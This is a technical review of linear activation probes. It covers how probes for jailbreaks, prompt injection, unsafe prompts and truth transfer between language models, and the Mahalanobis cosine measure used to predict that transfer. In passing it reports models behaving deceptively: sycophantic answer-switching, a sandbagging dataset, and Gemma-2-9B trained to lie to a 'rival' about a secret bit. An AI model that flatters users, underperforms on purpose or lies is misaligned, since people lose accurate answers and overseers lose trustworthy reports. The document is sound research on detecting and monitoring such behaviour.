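Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, five of them for the concepts below, and moved them to other models. These are the AUROCs, with a randomly initialised model as a control:

| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
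| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes still worked when moved to another model, even one from a different family, but the jailbreaking probe's AUROC fell by about 0.3 on Mistral. The harmful-content probe scored 0.632 on an untrained model, which suggests that part of the AUROC in that row comes from surface features of the text.

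Matching only the directions that the probes read can lower AUROC for concepts outside the set. A probe for privacy violations, which the set didn't include, had an AUROC of 0.681 on Qwen-3B with this method and 0.952 with full activations aligned. Lee and Kondor argue that full alignment hides a gap in coverage because users get no warning that the concept was missing from the set, but the probe did work with full alignment. The narrower method is useful for flagging missing concepts when there are no target labels to test with, but it is a poor choice if the aim is the highest AUROC.

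Alpman and Altun transferred probes among six models from four families. In one test, they changed the data as well as the model. They trained the probes on one collection of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Across 12 pairs of models, transferred difference-of-means probes had an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.976 for probes trained on the target model. Transferred logistic regression probes, with the penalty tuned on the source model, had an AUROC of 0.911.

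Difference-of-means probes transferred best between models, or tied for best, on all four main tasks. One reason is that directions along which the activations vary little tend to match poorly between models. Logistic regression with a weak penalty can rely on these directions, and tuning on source data favours a weak penalty because they help on the source model. Much the same trade-off arises in transfer between datasets.

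Matching the two models' activations more closely didn't produce better probes. Regression and neural networks fitted the 600 sentences more closely than a rotation did, but their median AUROC over the four tasks was 0.81 to 0.85, against 0.88 for the rotation. A flexible map learns to shrink directions that barely vary across ordinary sentences, and a probe may need those directions. On some tasks, the choice of sentences had a larger effect than the choice of map. Logistic regression probes were trained on one set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) and tested on another. Replacing encyclopedia prose with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised their AUROC from 0.835 to 0.944.

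In Alpman and Altun's comparison, the rotation also beat Bakker and Louizos's anchored method by 0.108 with logistic regression. The comparison may understate how well the anchored method can perform, because Bakker and Louizos take their anchors from the task's own training data, while Alpman and Altun's standard sentences are unrelated to the tasks.

The anchored method can also read a single layer, but its AUROC then depends heavily on which layer it reads. Bakker and Louizos tested probes predicting how a model judges the safety of its own answer. On one dataset, the mean AUROC after the move was 0.895 when they read each model at 85% of its depth, but only 0.775 at 80% and 0.746 at 90%. Reading all the layers gave 0.852 and didn't require target labels, which they needed to find the peak at 85%.

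### When the move fails

A probe moved to another model can fail even though the target model holds the information. Bakker and Louizos moved probes that predict, partway through a solution, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem will be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, the moved probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model had 0.787. Every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B failed in the same way on two-option TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on those questions, and probes moved to weak models did badly elsewhere too. A probe for correct exam answers reached 0.948 when moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved in the opposite direction was near chance, but even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682.

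Other failures come from the labels. In Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test, a prompt is positive if the target model changes its answer to suit the user, so the same prompt can be positive for one model and negative for another. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference of means and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. They attribute 31% of the difference-of-means drop to differing labels and the rest to a worse direction. This split is rough because the data contain only 32 distinct claims.

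### From a base model to its successors

A model fine-tuned from another starts with the same axes, so its developers may be able to reuse a probe without any alignment. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models. The distilled successors had been fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The probes detected unsafe prompts in XSTest, always on types of prompt left out of training:

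| Base model | AUROC on base | Same probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column is the angle between the difference-of-means directions in the two models. Llama's 35° rotation lowers AUROC only a little. If scores are normally distributed, a rotation by $\theta$ multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\cos\theta$, which is 0.82 for Llama and would lower an AUROC of 0.930 to about 0.886. The measured value was slightly higher, at 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect the probe's score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts.

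Chat versions of the same base models gave similar results, with AUROC changes of −0.006 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, moving the probe to either kind of successor changed AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053. Changing the dataset from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered AUROC far more, by 0.09 to 0.24 on the base models themselves.

Fine-tuning that is much lighter than distillation can harm a probe more. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, and ordinary linear probes for unsafe prompts lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, while anchored probes lost at most 0.04. The difference from distillation could arise because refusal training bears directly on the concept the probe detects, but the studies also chose layers differently. Leask and Al Moubayed found that poor transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned one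 is sometimes partly due to simple transformations of the activation space, which aligning the two models' activation spaces might undo.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference between models is informative only if the rest of the set-up is the same, whether researchers rerun a test on each model or move a probe from one model to another.

Tsatsos gave every model the raw prompt without chat formatting, so that a base model and its successors received identical tokens. This meant running the chat models outside their usual format. If the data are each model's own answers, the texts will differ, and one model's lies may just be easier to detect. Running each model on both sets of answers separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

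**Relative depth and pooling.** Comparing models at the same relative depth is fairer than using the same layer number, since layer 20 is 63% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only 25% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. Alpman and Altun read every model at 60% of its depth. It is also fair to choose each model's layer by the same rule on the same selection data, if every model has the same number of candidate layers. The tokens, averaging method, classifier and penalty should also be the same for every model.

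The same grader should label the data for every model. Even then, the number of positives can differ greatly between models. When Bakker and Louizos had one safety classifier label several newer models' answers to the same prompts, it marked only 1.0% to 4.8% as unsafe. One of the resulting AUROCs was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, which is too uncertain for a useful comparison.

Each model needs its own target-trained ceiling, which is the AUROC of a probe trained on that model. When Tsatsos moved the Qwen2.5-14B probe to the chat version, AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, but a probe trained on the chat version reached 0.951. The unsafe prompts had become easier to separate, and the old probe gained only about half of the improvement.

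## Explaining the AUROC from the geometry of the probes

On any one test dataset, a linear probe's AUROC depends only on the probe's direction. To explain why some directions transfer and others don't, researchers compare a probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the target dataset. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, predicts transfer poorly, even though two probes with the same direction rank the examples identically. A version that takes the test data into account predicts transfer almost perfectly, though partly for a less interesting reason than it first appears.

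### Why ordinary cosine misleads

The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The formula doesn't involve the activations, so a difference between the weights counts as much on an axis where the activations hardly vary as on one where they vary a lot.

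Two probes can have nearly opposite directions and still rank examples in almost the same order. Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, but the correlation between the two probes' scores is 0.98. The first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the same weight in both probes. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1, which a weight of 10 or −10 raises only to 1, so both scores mostly reflect the first entry. The directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) give the opposite result, with a cosine of 0.98 and a correlation of −0.98.

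In a real model, the usual problem is that many small, arbitrary weights hide what two probes have in common. Suppose two probes share a component of length 1 along a direction of high variance. Each also has random weights, with a total length of 3, spread over thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary. Their cosine is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though their scores may be practically identical. (A cosine of 0.1 isn't negligible in a space this large. With 8,192 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of only about 0.011.)

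In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations from Llama-3.3-70B have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of their truth probes. It did not separate definitional-to-empirical transfer, where the AUROC was 0.99, from transfer from sycophantic lying to definitional truth, where it was 0.60. A linear fit of AUROC to cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.56. The squared rank correlation was 0.75, so the cosine ranked the pairs roughly correctly. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between cosine and AUROC in their experiments.

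The ordinary cosine also can't explain why transfer tables are asymmetric. The cosine between probes A and B is the same in both directions, while the AUROC from A to B can be much higher than from B to A.

Measurements across models raise the same doubts. Probes that Tsatsos moved to distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a newly trained probe, although the rotation alone should have left only 82% to 86%. The angles also depended on how Tsatsos scaled the activations. Without scaling, a few very large entries dominated the cosine between the base and successor directions, so it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, depending on the training prompts.

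Bajwa and Poesio compare their five probes for each behaviour by ordinary cosine similarity and interpret values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". The weights do point in different directions, but this doesn't show that the probes would disagree about any text.

Ordinary cosine sometimes tracks transfer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at different layers of one model to predict a numerical measure of its preferences. From layer 29 to layer 59, the probes had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. They were nearly at right angles to the probes from layers 2 to 17. Predictions transferred well within the later layers and poorly between the early and late ones. Cosine may have tracked transfer here because all the probes predicted the same quantity, which could have made even their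 arbitrary weights similar.

### Weighting the cosine by the test data

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) puts the covariance of the test data into the formula:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the test activations, with both classes together. In the example with two entries, the numerator is 100 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 × (−10) = 99. The expression under each square root is 100 + 0.01 × 100 = 101, so the MCS is 99/101, or 0.98.

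The MCS is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For an activation $h$ from that data, the scores are $u^\top h$ and $v^\top h$, plus constants that don't affect a correlation. The covariance of the scores is $u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}v$, and their variances are $u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}u$ and $v^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}v$. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of the variances gives the correlation. You can therefore compute an MCS by scoring the test texts with both probes and correlating the two lists of scores, without building a matrix with 8,192 rows.

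The name can cause mistakes in code because the Mahalanobis distance between two data points uses the inverse of the covariance, while the MCS compares weight vectors and uses the covariance itself.

The MCS depends on the dataset as well as the two probes. If the variances in the example were swapped, giving the second entry the variance of 100, the MCS of the same two directions would be almost exactly −1. In a table of MCS values, the cell from A to B uses the covariance of dataset B, and the cell from B to A uses that of dataset A. The table can therefore be asymmetric, like a transfer table.

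### Deriving the relation between MCS and AUROC

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues reported that the MCS between a transferred probe and a target-trained probe predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but they did not explain why. Ying and colleagues derived the relation in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, published in June 2026.

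Let $w$ be the transferred probe's direction. As before, $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, both computed on the test dataset, which has equally many examples of each class. We assume the reference probe, which is trained on the target dataset, has the Fisher direction $w_{\text{ref}}=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Rescaling $w$ changes neither the AUROC nor the MCS, so we scale it so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1. The SNR, $s$, is then the gap between the two classes' mean scores, $w^\top\delta$.

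**Step 1: split the covariance.** Each class mean is half of $\delta$ away from the overall mean. The total covariance is therefore the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}}=\Sigma+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

Along $w$, the total variance of the scores is $1+s^2/4$.

**Step 2: get the AUROC from the SNR.** This is the formula used earlier for random directions. It holds for normally distributed scores because the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with mean $s$ and variance 2:

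$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

**Step 3: find the SNR of the reference.** No direction has a higher SNR than the Fisher direction. Its SNR is the Fisher distance,

$$z=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

which measures how well any linear probe could separate the classes.

**Step 4: compute the correlation.** Since $\Sigma w_{\text{ref}}=\delta$ and $\delta^\top w_{\text{ref}}=z^2$, the covariance between the two probes' scores is

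$$w^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,w_{\text{ref}}=w^\top\delta+\tfrac14\,(w^\top\delta)\,z^2=s\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right).$$

The variance of the reference's scores is $z^2+z^4/4$, or $z^2(1+z^2/4)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{MCS}=\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}.$$

**Step 5: let the Fisher distance grow.** As $z$ becomes large, $\sqrt{1+z^2/4}\,/z$ approaches ½, which leaves

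$$\mathrm{MCS}\to\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}.$$

In this limit, the AUROC and the MCS both depend on $s$ alone. Each follows an S-shaped curve that is steep near $s=0$ and flattens as $s$ grows. Because they flatten at similar rates, plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Near $s=0$, the AUROC rises by $1/(2\sqrt\pi)$ per unit of $s$ and the MCS by ½, so the line has a slope of $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.564:

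$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx0.5+0.564\times\mathrm{MCS}.$$

| SNR $s$ | MCS | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.447 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

At $s=1$ the line is 0.008 too low, and at $s=2$ it is 0.022 too low. It eventually becomes too high, reaching 1.064 at an MCS of 1, although the AUROC can't exceed 1. A line fitted to the exact curve at seven evenly spaced values of $s$ from −2 to 4 has an $R^2$ of 0.999, so the curvature alone lowers $R^2$ by only about 0.001.

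Only step 2 needs normally distributed scores. The formula for the MCS holds for any distribution with equal classes and these means and covariances, and for any transferred probe, however it was trained.

### How well the line fits

Ying and colleagues tested the relation on 24 datasets: ten on truth and deception, six on gender and eight general language benchmarks. They split each test dataset in half, used one half to train the reference and estimate the covariance, and measured the AUROC on the other. Their main results use logistic regression for the reference instead of the Fisher direction.

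They repeated this in eight conditions, covering three models and four layers of the largest one. The last column below comes from a simplified MCS that uses the variance of each activation entry but ignores correlations between entries.

| Model and layer | Datasets | $R^2$, MCS | $R^2$, ordinary cosine | $R^2$, variances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, 33 | Truth | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
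| Llama-3.3-70B, 20 | Truth | 0.990 | 0.628 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 50 | Truth | 0.963 | 0.422 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 65 | Truth | 0.976 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 33 | Gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 33 | General benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | Truth | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 19 | Truth | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

MCS predicted the AUROC far better than ordinary cosine did in every condition. The difference was largest on the general benchmarks, where ordinary cosine barely predicted the AUROC.

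The last column shows that rescaling each entry separately doesn't fix the ordinary cosine. The directions in which activations vary most combine many entries, so the full covariance is needed. Estimating that covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction for small samples, changed $R^2$ by at most 0.001.

The scores were roughly normal, as assumed. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of the cases checked, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within 1 of its normal value in 79%. The heaviest tails came mostly from the sycophantic set. Even severe departures from normality may not matter much. In simulations for the earlier paper, Ying and colleagues generated data from five distributions, some with very heavy tails or skew, and the $R^2$ was between 0.957 and 0.999 for MCS, compared with 0.012 to 0.553 for ordinary cosine.

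The points in each condition aren't independent, because ten datasets give 90 ordered pairs but only ten references. Agreement across conditions is therefore more convincing than any single $R^2$, although five of the eight conditions use largely the same truth datasets on Llama models.

### When the line breaks down

Ying and colleagues also violated the conditions of the derivation one at a time, using real activations for the conditions on the covariance and the reference, and simulated data for the other two.

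| Change | Data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Truth datasets, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 |
| Within-class covariance instead of total covariance | Truth datasets, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-means reference | Truth datasets, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 |
| Small Fisher distances that differ between datasets | Simulated | 0.666 |
| Class imbalance that differs between datasets | Simulated | 0.84 |

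If we use the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ instead of $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, the MCS is exactly $s/z$. It no longer flattens as $s$ grows, but the AUROC still does, so the plot is S-shaped. Each dataset also has its own $z$, so the same SNR gives a different MCS on each one.

A difference-of-means reference fails because two probes can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. For any reference $r$, the covariance between the scores is

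$$w^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,r=w^\top\Sigma\,r+\tfrac14\,(w^\top\delta)(r^\top\delta).$$

The first term measures how similarly the two probes respond to differences within a class. If both respond strongly to the length of a text, the term can be large even when neither probe separates the classes. With the Fisher direction as the reference, the term equals $w^\top\delta$, so a probe that doesn't separate the classes always has an MCS of zero. Only the reference probe needs to be close to the Fisher direction, so the transferred probe can be a difference-of-means probe.

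When the Fisher distance is small, the AUROC still rises almost linearly with the MCS on each dataset, but the slope varies from one dataset to another. The slope near the centre is $0.564/\sqrt{1+4/z^2}$. Since a Fisher distance of $z$ means that the best possible linear probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(z/\sqrt2)$, the slope can be worked out from the ceiling:

| Highest possible AUROC | Fisher distance $z$ | Slope near the centre |
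|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.51 |

The top two values are the ceilings for logic puzzles and competition mathematics in the transfer table of Zhang and colleagues. If those are close to the best that a linear probe can do, the same small MCS would predict about half as much ranking ability on the puzzles as on the mathematics, so a single line would not fit both datasets. Even a ceiling of 0.95 lowers the slope by about a quarter, so this matters even for datasets that aren't very hard.

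Class imbalance changes the ¼ in the formulas to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positives. With a large Fisher distance, the MCS is then $s/\sqrt{s^2+1/(\pi(1-\pi))}$. A probe with an SNR of 2 has an AUROC of 0.921 at any class balance, but its MCS is 0.71 with 50% positives, 0.51 with 10% and 0.13 with 0.4%. An MCS from a balanced benchmark therefore isn't comparable with one from a realistic stream of messages in which harmful requests are rare. Resampling the test data to equal classes, or giving each class equal weight in the covariance, removes this problem.

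### Analysis: the reference may contribute only its labels

The near-perfect fit has a simpler explanation than the one it seems to support, which is that transfer depends on how well a probe lines up with the direction the model uses for the new data. Ying and colleagues don't discuss the simpler explanation, but it follows from their formulas and the sizes of their datasets.

They attribute the common slope to large Fisher distances. The distances they report for individual datasets range from 22 to 2,725, and the averages for the eight conditions range from 103 to 1,451. These distances are too large to be measures of how well a probe separates new examples. By the formula in step 2, a Fisher distance of 20 implies an AUROC that falls short of 1 by about $10^{-45}$. The measured in-distribution AUROCs were above 0.95, and 0.95 corresponds to an SNR of about 2.3. Some datasets were surely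 easier, but even an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to an SNR of only 4.4.

The likely cause is that there were fewer examples than dimensions. The half of each dataset used for the reference had at most about 2,000 examples (about 185 for roleplaying), while the activations have 8,192 entries in the largest model and more than 3,500 in the smallest. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) explains that when the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one, some directions give all training examples in the same class the same score, which is called data piling. The spread within each class is then zero, so the ratio that defines the Fisher direction has no maximum. A perfect fit with so few examples is weak evidence of how well a direction will work on new data. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification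 with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that the direction with the widest gap between the two piles has a reputation for generalising poorly, because it depends too much on the training examples.

Ying and colleagues used the usual remedy of adding a constant, here $10^{-6}$, to every variance when they computed the Fisher direction. If the reported Fisher distances include the same constant, it largely determines their size. In directions where the training examples have no spread within a class, the squared distance is the squared gap divided by the constant. Making the constant 100 times smaller would then make the distance about ten times larger on the same data.

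If the reference separates its training data so well that every positive example has one score and every negative example has another, its scores are the labels on a different scale. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the MCS becomes the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels.

Statisticians have long known this quantity as the point-biserial correlation. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, provides tables for converting AUROCs into it. The conversion first turns the AUROC into Cohen's $d$, the gap between two group means in standard deviations, which is the SNR here. It then computes the correlation as $d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$ for groups of equal size, which is the limit in step 5. Salgado also gives the version for unequal groups, where the correlation shrinks as the share of positives moves away from 50%, the same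 effect as in the class-imbalance failure.

Under this reading, the experiment measures one probe's performance twice. The MCS measures how well the transferred probe's scores match the labels on one half of the test dataset, and the AUROC measures how well those scores rank the examples on the other half. Two random halves of a dataset should give similar results, so we should expect a high $R^2$.

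The MCS would predict the transferred probe's AUROC even if the reference probe had memorised its half of the data and ranked new examples at chance. The transferred probe was trained on other data, so its scores on the reference probe's half are a fair sample of its performance. A high MCS is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that the two probes found the same direction.

Three details fit this reading, although none of them proves it:

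- **The reference.** Logistic regression with a penalty doesn't pile its training examples completely, so its scores match the labels less exactly than those of the Fisher direction. Using the Fisher direction instead raised $R^2$ in six of the eight conditions, and on the general benchmarks it rose from 0.936 to 0.982.
- **The slope.** Ceilings between 0.95 and 0.999 imply central slopes of 0.43 to 0.51. The fitted slopes were mostly just below 0.564, the value for a reference that separates its data perfectly.
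- **Scores on new data.** In the study of rhetorical questions, the rank correlation between transferred and target-trained probes was often 0.5 or lower in deeper layers, despite decent AUROCs. If a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and the Fisher direction reaches 0.80, the formula gives a correlation of 0.84. Outside the reference's own training data, a decent AUROC apparently doesn't require such close agreement.

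Researchers could test the geometric explanation by replacing the reference's scores with the labels themselves and checking whether $R^2$ stays the same. They could also compute the correlation between the two probes on examples that neither was trained on. If the line still fits on those examples, with a slope that matches each dataset's real ceiling, the explanation would be much stronger.

These points make the $R^2$ of 0.98 closer to a consistency check than to a discovery about how the model represents truth. They don't make the derivation wrong, and the ordinary cosine still did badly with the same references and data.

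### What MCS is still useful for

MCS doesn't save any labelling when the reference is a target-trained probe. Training that probe takes labelled examples from the test dataset, which can be used to compute the transferred probe's AUROC directly. This calculation needs no assumptions about normal scores, class balance or the Fisher direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs target labels.

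The geometry is more useful for comparing two existing probes, because the correlation between their scores can be computed from unlabelled text. For example, a developer may want to replace a tested probe with one that reads fewer tokens. Scoring a sample of current traffic with both probes shows how closely they agree on that traffic, which the ordinary cosine between their directions can't show.

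However, two probes can have somewhat different AUROCs even when their scores are very highly correlated. For example, if the classes are balanced, the scores are normally distributed, and the old probe has an AUROC of 0.92, a correlation of 0.98 between the two probes' scores would still allow the new probe's AUROC to be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.98. The 4% of variance that the probes don't share could be entirely related to the label, although such an extreme case is unlikely.

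Researchers who report ordinary cosines between probes can also report the MCS and the dataset that supplied its covariance, with almost no extra work. If the ordinary cosine is low and the MCS is high, the probes differ mainly in directions that hardly affect their scores on that dataset. Their scores may still differ on another dataset, where activations vary more along those directions.

Predicting the AUROC without any target labels would be much more valuable. For future work, Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes pairs of opposite statements, such as a claim and its negation, and looks for a direction that gives confident, opposite answers for the two. The covariance needs no labels either, so the whole calculation could run on unlabelled text.

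Nobody should rely on this until it has been tested, for three reasons. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so the predicted AUROC could be 0.8 or 0.2. The direction may also track some other property that differs within the pairs, such as the presence of "not". And because the reference is trained without labels, the MCS would measure agreement with whatever direction CCS produced. The result for difference-of-means references shows that the prediction weakens quickly when the reference isn't close to the Fisher direction.

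*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) examines a pattern found in many image-recognition networks. Across networks, accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with accuracy on the original data, and the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows the same line. Researchers can fit this line from the agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. Baek and colleagues show that the pattern also appears in linear classifiers when each class is normally distributed, and they test their results on corrupted photographs.

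Agreement between probes on language models doesn't show that they are correct. When the probes on five models all reversed the ranking from roleplaying to sandbagging, they may well have agreed with one another. A method based on agreement alone could mistake a shared reversal for success, so even a small labelled sample from the new dataset would be worth having to check whether the ranking is reversed.

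## What the result says about the model's representations

Researchers often use an OOD AUROC to support a claim about the model, for example that it has one general representation of truth, or a separate one for each task. Such a claim needs further assumptions, and most of the disagreement in this literature is about those assumptions, because the measurements agree fairly well.

### What a high AUROC can mean

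A probe transfers when some feature predicts the label in the same way in both datasets. That feature can be the concept itself or a cue in the text. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons had an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that saw only the wording reached 0.49 on the same transfer, so wording is unlikely to explain the probes' result.

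The results of Liu and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their probes were about 70% accurate on tasks outside the training mixture, which they take as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane". But for many of their datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while the true ones came from the original data, so a probe could transfer among those datasets by recognising GPT-4's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the difference-of-means probe still reached 82.6% on SciQ, one of the datasets that came with its own wrong answers. The general risk remains that datasets built the same way share a cue even when their topics and tasks differ.

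Ruling out textual cues still leaves properties such as being commonly believed, which only examples where belief and truth disagree can separate from truth.

### What a low AUROC can mean

A low AUROC may mean that the two datasets share no useful direction, or that they share one but the training data didn't single it out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the second case with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial evaluated.

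Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials to predict the bit from the last layer, and its AUROC on rival trials was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival activations. The bit could still be read from those activations with a linear probe, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The labels explain the result. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which one the probe tracks. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer gets the true bit backwards. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

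The comparison has two weaknesses. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just read a stored copy of it. Neither affects the main point that an AUROC near 0 doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

Probing the wrong layer can produce the same kind of failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well.

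Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along two directions. The first separates true from false in affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, and the second works for both. At layer 7 their shares were about 38% and 10%. At layer 12 both were about 33%, and in the middle layers the second direction had the larger share. Someone who studied only layer 7 could have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth, at least for negation.

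### The case for task-specific truth

Azizian and colleagues make the most detailed argument that truth directions depend on the task. They had three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B) answer questions from seven datasets, which cover general questions (NQ and SimpleQA), general reading comprehension (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model graded the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer was correct.

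Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, worked on one another's data. Most other transfers failed. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which, according to the layer sweep by Stacey and colleagues, is a poor place to look for transfer. But Azizian and colleagues got similar results at 75% of the model's depth, one token earlier, and in the other two models.

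They then looked for the cause in the geometry:

- **Cosines.** Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The pair for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.
- **Sparse probes.** They also trained probes with an L1 penalty. For most pairs of tasks, the entries with nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%. For TriviaQA and NQ the overlap exceeded 30%.
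- **Clusters.** In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer.

This geometric evidence is weaker than it looks. Random directions in a space with this many dimensions have cosines very close to zero, so 0.5 is too loose a cutoff for calling two directions "near-orthogonal". The ordinary cosine is also a poor guide to whether two probes give similar scores.

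Low overlap between sparse probes has a similar problem. When several entries carry much the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily, so two probes for the same task can use different entries. The overlap between probes trained on two halves of one dataset would provide a baseline. The clusters don't prevent transfer by themselves, because adding the same vector to all of a dataset's activations leaves the AUROC on that dataset unchanged.

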